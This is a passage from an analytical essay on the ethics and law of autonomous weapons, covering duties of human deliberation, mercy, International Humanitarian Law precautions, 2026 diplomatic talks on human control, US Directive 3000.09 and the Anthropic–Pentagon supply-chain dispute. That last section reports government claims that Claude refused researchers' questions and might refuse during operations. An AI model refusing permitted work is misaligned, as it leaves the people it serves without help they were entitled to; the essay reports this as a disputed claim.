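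This narrower duty is the most defensible part of the moral case, and it still rules some things out. Suppose the commander had released the same weapon for a month over an enormous area that every civilian had left, without knowing which enemy units would cross it or what their deaths would achieve. Suppose too that the weapon never struck anyone who was wounded or surrendering. Every killing might then comply with IHL, but the commander would have violated the narrower duty by arranging for people to die without considering whether their deaths were necessary. An officer who laid a minefield with the same disregard would violate it too. That result is reasonable, and it does not make all long-range weapons immoral.

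Sources differ on whether states have already recognised such a duty. The 2013 United Nations report, citing Asaro, lists the lack of human deliberation among the reasons for the ban on landmines, while the ICRC attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects.

The narrow duty is an independent requirement, because a commander can breach it without breaking IHL. It supports limits on how long, how widely and for what purpose someone may use an autonomous weapon, but not a rule that a machine must never select a person, because a commander can think carefully about an attack and still leave the selection to the machine. Supporters of the absolute rule would have to defend Asaro's stricter duty and accept what it implies about artillery.

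### The loss of mercy

Heyns observes that an attack currently has to pass two tests. It must be legal, and a human must think it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second test, so no soldier can reject an attack as "lawful, but it's awful". His example of such a judgment is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

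Heyns thinks that even the hope of humane treatment has value. Few soldiers under attack have a realistic chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but the possibility has never disappeared completely, and he believes the world would be bleaker without it. In his 2013 United Nations report, he adds that machines built to meet the minimum standards expected of soldiers could not exceed them.

The same report sets out much of the opposing argument, noting that robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic, anger or prejudice, and that they do not rape. Replacing soldiers with machines removes the people who might show mercy along with those who might commit atrocities. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and Stigler's story does not settle it, since Heyns himself calls the case extraordinary.

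Designers might also be able to build in restraint. A robot has no life of its own to protect, so it could approach a suspected fighter and shoot only after he had fired. Such a rule might save more people than occasional acts of pity, but Heyns expects market pressure to favour weapons that use all the force the law allows. A man spared by a programmed rule is as alive as one spared by pity, though one can object that the rule is not mercy, because nobody looked at him and decided to spare him.

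The use of artillery does not defeat this argument, because how much chance of mercy is lost depends on whom the machine replaces. A rifleman who saw the soldier in the desert could have let him go. A gun crew many miles away could not have, so replacing them with a machine would remove much less chance of mercy.

Heyns also worries that, in the longer term, people may have less reason to prevent wars if machines do the killing. People who have fought wars pass on what they learned about the harm war does, and the 2013 report gives the founding of the United Nations after two world wars as an example. This worry is plausible, but it is a prediction, and remotely piloted weapons may have a similar effect. The loss of mercy is therefore a harm to weigh against a weapon's benefits, but it is not proof that every killing by a machine is wrong.

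### A hypothetical choice between ten civilian deaths and six

Suppose a government planning a campaign can choose between two policies. Under the human-approved policy, an officer approves every strike, and planners expect 10 civilian deaths. Under the autonomous policy, weapons select their own targets within areas that commanders have set, and planners expect 6. Under either policy, 34 enemy soldiers die, the military result is the same, and every strike complies with international humanitarian law. It is disputed whether real machines would do better than people, but the example assumes they would in order to isolate the moral question.

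Some of the six civilians killed in the autonomous strikes would have survived the human-approved ones, which would have killed ten. But nobody knows beforehand who they are. If 10,000 civilians share the danger equally, the autonomous policy lowers each person's risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, so each of them has a reason to prefer it. Francis and Karhu argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that not knowing who will be harmed and who will benefit can justify a choice at the programming stage that would be unjustifiable for someone acting at the moment of the strike.

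Sparrow gives little weight to what the civilians would prefer, because people who must choose between two threats to their lives are not giving meaningful consent. That is a good reason to deny that their preference justifies the campaign, but if the campaign is going ahead anyway, their preference is still relevant to which policy treats them better. Sparrow also argues that nobody can excuse killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other forces kill three. But he was writing about deliberate or negligent killing, and in this example all the deaths are incidental to lawful attacks.

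**If the wrong is to the victim** and is absolute, the government must choose the human-approved policy and accept four more expected civilian deaths. If the wrong can be weighed, the answer depends on who suffers it. The soldiers' deaths are the same under both policies and cancel out. If each civilian death counts as 1 and *w* is the additional wrong of being killed by a machine, the human-approved policy scores 10 and the autonomous policy scores 6 plus 40*w*, because machines kill 40 people in all. The autonomous policy is worse if *w* is greater than 0.1, meaning that the indignity of death by machine is more than a tenth as bad as a civilian death. If lawful targets suffer no such wrong, it applies only to the six civilians, and *w* would have to exceed two-thirds. The case for refusing the autonomous policy therefore depends heavily on the claim that machines wrong the soldiers they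 kill, which is difficult to establish.

Jenkins and Purves would deny that using a machine adds any wrong to a lawful killing. They argue that if sending soldiers would be permissible, choosing autonomous weapons instead to kill fewer civilians is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

Heyns would reject the arithmetic, since he thinks limits on force are not "simply a numbers game". He points out that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives. But when a government refuses to torture a bomber, the bomber does the killing, whereas a government that refuses the autonomous policy kills the additional civilians in its own strikes. It could avoid killing them by calling off the campaign or finding a third policy. Sharkey notes that human commanders could use the better information that machines provide. If officers with that help could also bring the expected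 deaths down to six, the government would not have to choose between human control and fewer deaths. The conflict would remain only where requiring human approval led to more deaths, perhaps because it took too long.

If the wrong is the loss of mercy, the civilian figures need no adjustment, because the ten deaths expected under human approval already reflect both the officers' mercy and their mistakes. The figures for soldiers might need one. If the officers would have spared five enemy soldiers without affecting the result, the human-approved policy would kill 39 people in total and the autonomous policy 40. The 2013 United Nations report also warned that fewer deaths in each conflict could still mean more deaths overall if wars became more frequent. The autonomous policy would kill more civilians than the human-approved one if it made campaigns so easy to start that the government fought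 more than five for every three it would otherwise have fought.

**If the fault is in delegating**, Asaro's strict duty rules out the autonomous policy, even if that policy were expected to kill 1 person and the human-approved policy 10. It also rules out the human-approved policy unless the officers really consider the people they are about to kill. The narrower duty permits the autonomous policy, provided that the commanders who set the areas think seriously about who will be there and whether the attacks are necessary. The narrower duty applies equally to officials who insist on human approval, because they too are deciding in advance about people they cannot identify, and they must be able to justify the four additional deaths.

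## The view that existing law already requires human control

Thinking seriously about an attack before ordering it is a moral duty, but many governments and lawyers believe that IHL already requires that and more. They derive a requirement of human control from the existing rules, and do not claim that any treaty article mentions it. Denmark's delegate took this position at the GGE on the afternoon of 1 September 2026, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate said that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that using an autonomous weapon always takes some human involvement because nobody could comply with the existing rules without it. On this view, states still need to spell out what human control involves.

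### What Article 57 demands

The argument starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions. In all military operations, attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify targets, weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. The article also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Several military powers, including the United States, Israel and India, never joined the protocol, but the ICRC finds the same duties in customary law, which binds them too.

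An officer cannot compare expected harm with anticipated advantage without some idea of what the weapon will do, and even a correct judgement protects no one if the weapon then does something else. The ICRC therefore holds that users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, direct them at a military target and limit them. Its delegate called this "control over effects" and told the GGE that the requirement comes from existing rules and is not new. France gave much the same account in the morning session, according to the United Nations transcript. It said commanders must reasonably anticipate that the weapon will hit a specific military objective and that incidental damage will stay limited, and that how they achieve this depends on the system and the mission.

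Anticipating a weapon's effects takes some technical knowledge. In its position paper, the ICRC argues that just as an officer who orders a laser-guided strike needs to know that smoke can defeat the laser, the user of an autonomous weapon needs to know what its sensors measure and whether darkness, weather or enemy jamming will affect them. The ICRC compares it to "blind firing" to use a weapon whose software keeps learning after launch, and considers such a weapon unlawful in any setting because nobody can predict or explain what will trigger a strike.

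Limits on time and area matter as much as accuracy. Suppose a weapon is set to attack troop carriers in a district that six civilian lorries cross every hour, and it mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a troop carrier. In half an hour it will encounter about three lorries, and the chance that it wrongly strikes one is about 3 per cent. In a full day it will encounter 144, and its operators should expect one or two wrong strikes. The ICRC regards an attack as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set the weapon off. By that standard, the day-long mission would be unlawful, while the half-hour mission with the same weapon is easier to defend.

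None of this explains why a person has to make the judgements. The ICRC points to context that a target profile may miss, and not only when soldiers surrender. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so. Sri Lanka's delegate argued that assessing proportionality and recognising surrender require reasoning that machines "simply cannot perform". This argument depends on the limits of machines, so it weakens as they get better at interpreting a scene.

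A stronger answer is that the law places its duties on people, who cannot fulfil them by delegating them. Czechia's delegate drew a useful distinction. A machine may recognise and classify objects, but people must decide the conditions for attacking a given category of target and whether to use the weapon in a given operation. For example, a machine can identify an object as a tank of a certain type, but a person must decide whether tanks of that type in that valley are lawful targets today. This does not require the person to look at each tank.

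### Whether a judgement before launch is enough

If people can make these judgements in advance, they might make them once and then leave the weapon alone. A sentence in the chair's draft seemed to allow this. It let people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with IHL. (The chair presented a revised text as a compromise on 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript.)

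Pakistan's delegate objected to the word "provided" because a state could satisfy the sentence by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no way to constrain what the weapon did next. The determination would then replace control instead of guiding it. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

Suppose an officer studies the latest images of a road, finds no civilians, and launches a weapon that will search the road for an enemy column for six hours. She cannot recall it. Two hours later, lorries full of refugees turn onto the road. She watches them on a drone feed but can do nothing to protect them. She was careful, so she has complied with the law if it demands only care, but on Pakistan's view she never had control.

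According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland proposed different wording that morning. It would require people to retain both the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Ireland's delegate said this did not mean constant direct control, and that existing state practice already meets the standard. The wording was meant to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely, because that decision becomes less meaningful as the mission goes on. Austria also said it could not accept a one-off authorisation. It described judgement and control as a loop in which people assess the situation, decide what control is needed, and may then have to reassess.

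Norway's delegate gave three reasons for insisting on human control. It keeps people central to the use of force as they become able to delegate more tasks to machines. It underlines that people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts. It also underlines that they must be able to apply their conclusions to the weapon, so that the weapon keeps operating as its commanders intended. The last two reasons follow from IHL. The first is of a different kind, because someone could want people to remain central even if machines obeyed the law perfectly. Norway may therefore also have a moral concern, although its legal argument does not depend on one.

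Norway accepted that a judgement before activation is sometimes enough. But it read the duty of constant care as requiring commanders to reassess when circumstances change, and it wanted the text to include this. It also suggested limiting how many times a weapon may strike before someone has to authorise it again.

The United Kingdom and Canada also put judgement first, but they are less specific about which controls must follow from it. The British delegate said that Article 57 calls for judgements about expected effects and military advantage, and that armed forces give effect to them through "measures of control". Human mechanisms are only some of these measures. Others would presumably include a programmed boundary that the weapon cannot cross. For Canada, human judgement determines how much control a situation needs, and whether people exercise it directly or indirectly, before the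 attack or during it. Canada did not think that users must apply every measure in the chair's list, which included limits on duration and area and a means of switching the weapon off. The ICRC thought they must, although the details would vary. Stop Killer Robots offered a way to combine the two ideas, saying that control should always be sufficient but the measures needed to achieve it may differ.

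Article 57 supports Pakistan and Ireland up to a point. Many of its duties require only what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, and the officer on the road cannot recall a weapon that has no recall function. That limit alone would let an army reduce its legal duties by buying weapons it cannot stop. But the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If a remotely piloted drone could have attacked the column and spared the refugees, the officer may have broken the law by choosing a weapon she could not recall.

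But if she had no alternative, Article 57 does not clearly forbid the launch, as long as the harm she could expect at the time was not excessive. Existing law therefore often requires a capacity to intervene, but Ireland's wording would have required it for every use.

### Air defence and the point of no return

Singapore's delegate called Ireland's condition impossible to meet in air defence, where operators have only seconds to react. Singapore also thought that giving effect to human judgement throughout a weapon's operation implied constant control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy. It pointed out that the law requires a judgement about expected effects, not perfect prediction.

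Norway answered that Singapore had misread the proposal. Whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply its outcome to the weapon, but the law does not require a fresh judgement every second. For example, before the crew of a ship's anti-missile gun switch it to automatic, they check that no civilian aircraft are in the sector it covers. The law requires nothing more of them during the few seconds in which the gun detects and destroys a missile. If they learn ten minutes later that an airliner has strayed towards the ship, they must reconsider, and they need a way to block off that sector or switch off the gun.

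This is a good answer to the objection about seconds, but Singapore had reason to read Ireland's wording as it did. Germany otherwise liked the sentence but proposed cutting its last words, "throughout the operation of the system", because they could suggest constant oversight. Finland wanted the same cut, and its delegate observed that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

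Finland added that an autonomous weapon's software could abort the attack at any stage. This is a harder problem for supporters of human control than Singapore's objection. The clause of Article 57 on cancelling attacks, unlike the one on planning them, does not specify who must do it. If a weapon recognises an ambulance and breaks off faster than any operator could, it gives civilians the protection the clause is meant to provide. The ICRC replies that such features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. An operator who can also step in must still do so. But this makes the operator an additional safeguard where feasible, and does not show that there must always be one.

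The two sides were closer in practice than their principles suggest. The United States agrees with Israel and Türkiye that human control is not a legal rule in itself, but in response to Ireland's worry about long missions, it proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". The remaining disagreement was largely about what a state should do when intervention is not feasible. Under Ireland's wording the state should not use the weapon, but the American wording allows it to do so if it meets the other requirements.

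### The responsibility gap

Supporters also argue that the law requires human control because someone must be held responsible. According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka's delegate pointed out that liability for war crimes depends on a person's intent and knowledge. If control becomes purely technical, it will be very difficult to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure.

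Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" gave the best-known version, about machines far more independent than the Harpy. He argued that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he found no one who could be held responsible for deaths these machines cause. The programmers cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, and they may have warned the army of that. The commander does not control the machine's choices, so it would be unfair to blame her for them. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

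The simplest reply is that the commander is responsible for the launch, whatever the machine does afterwards. The ICRC takes this view and insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. An officer who sends a weapon she cannot predict into a crowded town is at fault for sending it, just as someone who releases a tiger in a market is at fault even though the tiger chooses whom to attack. The fault is more serious the less predictable the weapon is, so if the officer cannot foresee what it will do, as Sparrow assumes, she is more to blame.

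Criminal law only partly follows this reasoning. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who was merely careless would probably escape conviction there.

The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. It does not cover the acts of a machine, because a machine cannot commit a crime. Canada's principle that commanders answer for force by a machine as they do for force by a human subordinate makes sense as military policy, but a criminal court could not convict a commander on that basis unless the law already made the commander's own conduct a crime.

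A state can be held responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. Australia, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Ukraine disagree about much else, but all cited state responsibility as relevant law at the GGE. State responsibility gives victims a claim in principle, but states seldom pay, and when they do, the money comes from taxpayers.

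The remaining gap consists of cases where a weapon kills civilians and the state may owe compensation, but no individual has done anything bad enough to be a crime. Ordinary weapons produce such cases too. If a bomb's steering fins jam and it hits a house, the crew will probably not go to prison. Sparrow would distinguish this case because the bomb did not choose the house, though it is unclear why that should matter to the family inside. Autonomous weapons could make these cases more common, because designers, testers and officers may each contribute a little to a bad outcome. Tighter control would help, since an officer who confines a weapon to a small area for a short time has less excuse for failing to foresee what happens there.

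The responsibility argument therefore supports limits that make a weapon's behaviour foreseeable. It gives little reason to object to the killing of the soldier in the desert, because nobody committed a crime against him. The commander who sent the weapon to kill enemy soldiers can be held responsible for his death, even though she did not know which of them would die.

### The soldier whom nobody singled out

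The commander in the desert can have full control over the weapon's effects. Reconnaissance has found only enemy soldiers, so she can anticipate what the weapon will strike. She directs its effects by choosing the area and the target profile, and limits them by setting it to switch off after twenty minutes. Suppose she can also recall it, and it reliably holds its fire when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. She has then made the judgements that Norway and the ICRC derive from Article 57, and can act on them if anything changes. She has complied with the law even though no human singled out the soldier the weapon kills.

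The ICRC doubts that cases in real battles are so clear-cut. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A swarm that could not recognise fighters who were already out of action might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on denying quarter. These are strong reasons for caution with present weapons, but they concern unlawful deaths and would weaken if the weapons became good enough at recognising who is protected.

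The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC presents the ban as one of several rules that are "additional and complementary to existing IHL". If IHL already required a human to choose each person who dies, much of the ban would be unnecessary.

Sri Lanka reads the law more strictly. Its delegate opposed the word "indirectly" because it would let machines attack without real-time human supervision, though she remained open to a compromise. By her reading, the commander in the desert did not comply with IHL, since nobody checked the man's status when the weapon struck. This would bring the law much closer to the moral principle. But a gun crew shelling a trench does not check either, and IHL does not require them to stop because someone they cannot see may have raised his hands. Sri Lanka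 would have to explain why someone using a weapon that can at least observe its target has a stricter duty under the same law.

Some governments with moral objections still made legal arguments in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru's delegate recalled the country's past support for meaningful human control but accepted the chair's wording as a compromise. Peru's conditions were that people, not the system, keep control, and that they can determine from the anticipated effects that an attack will comply with IHL. These conditions are more specific than anything in the joint replies Peru signed, and they treat human control as a requirement derived from IHL.

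In Geneva, Egypt proposed making human judgement and control mandatory "to ensure compliance with IHL". Its delegate said this wording was meant to reassure states that did not want an independent rule. Yet in 2024 Egypt had objected even to a machine with perfect legal judgement. The proposal would still require human control over such a machine, but only to ensure legal compliance, so a state that could comply without that control could reasonably ask why it was needed.

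Mali's delegate asked how states could guarantee that machines would not take over decisions that lead to human deaths. A duty to control a weapon's effects cannot guarantee this, because a commander can fulfil that duty and still let the weapon select each person it kills.

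## The view that existing law is enough without a separate rule on control

Some governments accept a law that lets commanders leave the choice of each target to a weapon, as long as the attack is lawful. They agree that obeying IHL will usually require some human control over autonomous weapons. But they oppose a separate obligation to maintain control, which a state could breach even when its attacks broke no other rule. Israel, Türkiye, Russia and the United States argue this most firmly, though they differ on how much existing law requires of people.

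### Results and methods

IHL mostly leaves armies free to choose how they comply. An artillery crew must not fire at civilians, but no treaty tells the crew whether to aim by eye, by radar or from map coordinates. According to the automatic United Nations (2026) transcript of the GGE on 1 September, Israel's delegate treated human control the same way. He said that judgement and control are "not themselves a standalone rule of IHL" but possible ways of complying with it. He therefore wanted the group's text to focus on the legal outcome rather than the decision-making process that leads to it.

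The chair's draft required people to "determine" that an attack will comply with IHL. Israel proposed requiring only that the use of the weapon "will comply", because in its view IHL does not demand a human determination. The draft also barred a weapon from substantially changing its mission parameters unless a person authorised the change, while Israel would have barred only changes that violate IHL. If a weapon were searching a valley for an enemy column and the column crossed into the next valley, the draft would probably require a person to approve the new search area. Israel's wording would let the weapon follow the column by itself, provided that the resulting attack was lawful.

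IHL does not fully support Israel's position on the first of these edits. The duties in Article 57, which the ICRC also finds in customary law, govern conduct as well as results, so an officer who fires blindly into a town violates them even if the shots happen to kill only soldiers.

In the same United Nations transcript, the American delegation took a more careful line. It said that the IHL rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. What is feasible affects how thorough the assessment is, but someone must always make one. The delegation found the draft too weak where it asked only that users "can" limit a weapon's effects, since the law requires them to do so where necessary. But it thought the text should allow for cases where deactivating a weapon, or intervening while it operates,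 is not feasible. On this account, people have duties before an attack, but the law does not fix how much control they must keep once it has started.

Six months earlier, at the GGE's March session, the United States had resisted the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Varella coordinates Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty, and she reports that many delegations thought the American phrase too weak to protect civilians.

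Under the American phrase, compliance would depend on what people knew and how carefully they acted. Suppose a commander uses a well-tested weapon, chooses an empty road and sets a short time limit, but the weapon hits a bus because of a fault that no test had revealed. She has complied, because she acted in good faith and with care. The phrase is less satisfactory if she knew from the start that she could not recall the weapon, because it leaves unclear whether care includes choosing one that she can stop. By September the gap had narrowed. Pakistan's delegate recalled an American suggestion that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon.

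Türkiye's statement on the last day of the GGE makes it harder to say which existing law is supposed to be enough. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "must" in the report reflects obligations states already have, and applies to each state only as far as its own obligations go. The delegate also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and the delegate declined to acknowledge that the report's wording reflects settled customary law. Two governments can therefore both be content with existing law but accept different duties. Even someone who thinks existing law already implies a requirement of human control has a reason to want a treaty, because it would commit every party to the same precautions.

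Russia goes further. At the September meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference, its delegate saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or bans, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that autonomous weapons already offer large advantages that can reduce harmful effects relevant to IHL, but he gave no figures. Russia would also let each state choose its own forms of control, which would leave other governments with no agreed standard for disputing a state's claim that its weapon is controlled. A March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint lists Russia and the United States among the opponents of new binding instruments.

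A government can support new text on autonomous weapons without accepting control as a separate duty. Australia's delegate told the GGE that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL and not a distinct legal obligation. Yet in 2025 Australia joined the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and others in submitting draft articles on prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law" (in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). These states would set out what IHL implies for autonomous weapons without adding a duty of control.

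South Korea belongs with this group. Israel's delegate named it among the states that read the chair's list of control measures as practical tools that a state need not apply every time. But South Korea did not insist on wording that said so. The United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September its delegate was generally ready to accept the chair's revised text as it stood.

India's position is harder to place because either side could agree with its statement at a United Nations session in June 2026. NDTV reports that India's representative said human accountability must remain central to military decisions involving AI, and that talks on autonomous weapons must stay grounded in "operational realities".

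### Weapons that a rule on control could forbid

The practical argument for this position is that a rule on control could stop armies from using the weapon that would do the least harm. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher in a wood beside a village is firing on a city. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so nobody can steer a drone or approve its target. The commander's staff expect five villagers to die if she shells the wood, and one if she sends an autonomous munition that recognises the launcher and carries a small warhead. Neither attack would be disproportionate. If the law required a person to approve every target an autonomous weapon strikes, she could not use the munition, but she could still shell the wood.

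Under existing law, by contrast, Article 57 may oblige a commander who has both weapons to use the munition. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt made a similar argument in "Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law" (2013), his reply to a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban. He thought it wrong to ban weapons that nobody had yet built, because armies would then be unable to use any that turned out to be safer for civilians than the weapons they already had.

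Schmitt separated two legal questions that he thought campaigners had treated as one: whether a weapon is unlawful by its nature, and whether somebody has used it unlawfully. A weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is not unlawful by nature if there are places, such as an empty desert or the open sea, where it can attack only military targets. Existing law already forbids using the same weapon in a town, without treating the weapon itself as unlawful.

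Proportionality is a harder test, because someone has to judge how much a target is worth. Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to do this well. He suggested that people could set a deliberately low limit in advance on the civilian harm they would accept for each kind of target, such as a tank. The weapon would estimate how many civilians were nearby and hold its fire if the number exceeded the limit. But the value of a tank changes during a battle. A tank leading an assault on a hospital matters far more than one its crew has abandoned, so no single limit suits both. A low limit would protect civilians near the abandoned tank but sometimes let the attacking tank through. That may be an acceptable tradeoff, although people would have to keep revising the limit as the battle developed.

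In "Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman predicted that autonomy would arrive in small steps. A ship's crew might first approve each shot at an incoming missile, then only supervise as missiles became faster, and later let the same system fire at the aircraft or boats that launched them. None of these steps is an obvious place for a ban to begin. Anderson and Waxman also held that the morality of a weapon depends on how well it behaves, not on whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. People who morally object to killing by machine disagree.

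Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States and its allies to develop common standards, applying existing law through weapons reviews and explaining publicly how they did so. This programme is more demanding than Russia's, and it depends on governments being open about weapons they have good reason to keep secret.

The rocket launcher is a good objection to a rule that a person must approve every target. It is an equally good objection to Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation, if that means being able to stop a munition despite the jamming. It is a much weaker objection to the ICRC's idea of control over effects, because the commander knows what the munition recognises and can limit it to the wood and to a few minutes. A rule requiring such limits would let her use the munition. The example therefore supports flexible wording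 but gives little reason to do without a rule.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a written policy on its own autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

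In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States explained that "appropriate" in that phrase is a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It added that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A person must decide whether, where and why to use it, but does not have to approve each target. The commander in the desert would meet this standard if she had properly considered the area, the enemy and the time limit.

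Much of the directive concerns procedure. The Department of Defense summarises it as requiring that a weapon be shown to be reliable and effective under realistic conditions. People who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must also normally approve a weapon that selects its own targets, before formal development and again before the forces receive it. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

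The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities, and it bans no weapon outright. When the department revised it in January 2023, an official, Michael Horowitz, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He also called the revision "not a major policy change".

Critics can fairly point out that a government can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the latest update of the US policy to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, however, the president ordered the secretary of defence in a memorandum to issue a new version within 90 days and to review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its report in Geneva. It is unclear whether the secretary met it.

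Some senators want to put parts of the policy into law, where a secretary could not amend them alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not explain what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

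Bill text that the Office of Senator Coons (2026) published in June is more specific. The department would have to classify each autonomous weapon by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. Operators would keep a way to deactivate systems that behaved illegally or in unintended ways. This seems firmer than the American delegation's proposal in Geneva, under which such measures would apply only "to the extent feasible". The requirement for human judgement still derives from the risk, so a weapon that posed very little risk would need very little judgement.

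### Anthropic and the Department of War

American officials applied similar reasoning to a supplier. The US military was already using Anthropic's Claude AI models. In early 2026 the Pentagon sought the right to use them for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In effect, the Pentagon was asking for what American diplomats wanted in Geneva, that the law be the only limit.

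Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of the state of the technology. According to Varella, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and troops does not exist today. Neither reason would apply to a reliable system with proper oversight. On this evidence, Anthropic's position was much closer to Canada's than to Costa Rica's, even though its refusal covered lawful uses.

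After the talks failed, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. The designation, made under two separate statutes, lets the government bar its contractors from using the company's products. Within hours of the first announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the department. Varella quotes the reported wording, under which OpenAI's system may not direct such weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If that wording is accurate, it restricts the department very little, because Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate judgement, which is not the same as control, and the department can change the directive without asking OpenAI.

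Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, has defended its decision on practical grounds. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's models were "definitely" a supply chain risk because the company's terms of use do not permit what the department needs, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two uses MeriTalk describes. He also said the department was not using Claude for war activities, but the same report says the military had used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

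In court the department argued that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Both sides were worried about reliability, Anthropic because a model might attack the wrong target and the department because it might refuse to help attack the correct one.

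The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California found one unlawful, partly because it retaliated for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and the law firms. The majority held that the statute does not require the supplier to have hostile intent and that Hegseth's reasonable concern was enough.

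Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The litigation concerns the government's power over its suppliers, so a final ruling either way would not decide whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or safe.

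### Whether machines would harm fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose research the US Army helped to fund, contributed most to the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. One reason he gave was that robots feel no fear or anger, which Heyns also acknowledged. He added that robots can combine readings from many sensors faster than people can, and that robots serving beside soldiers might improve the soldiers' behavior by recording and reporting abuses.

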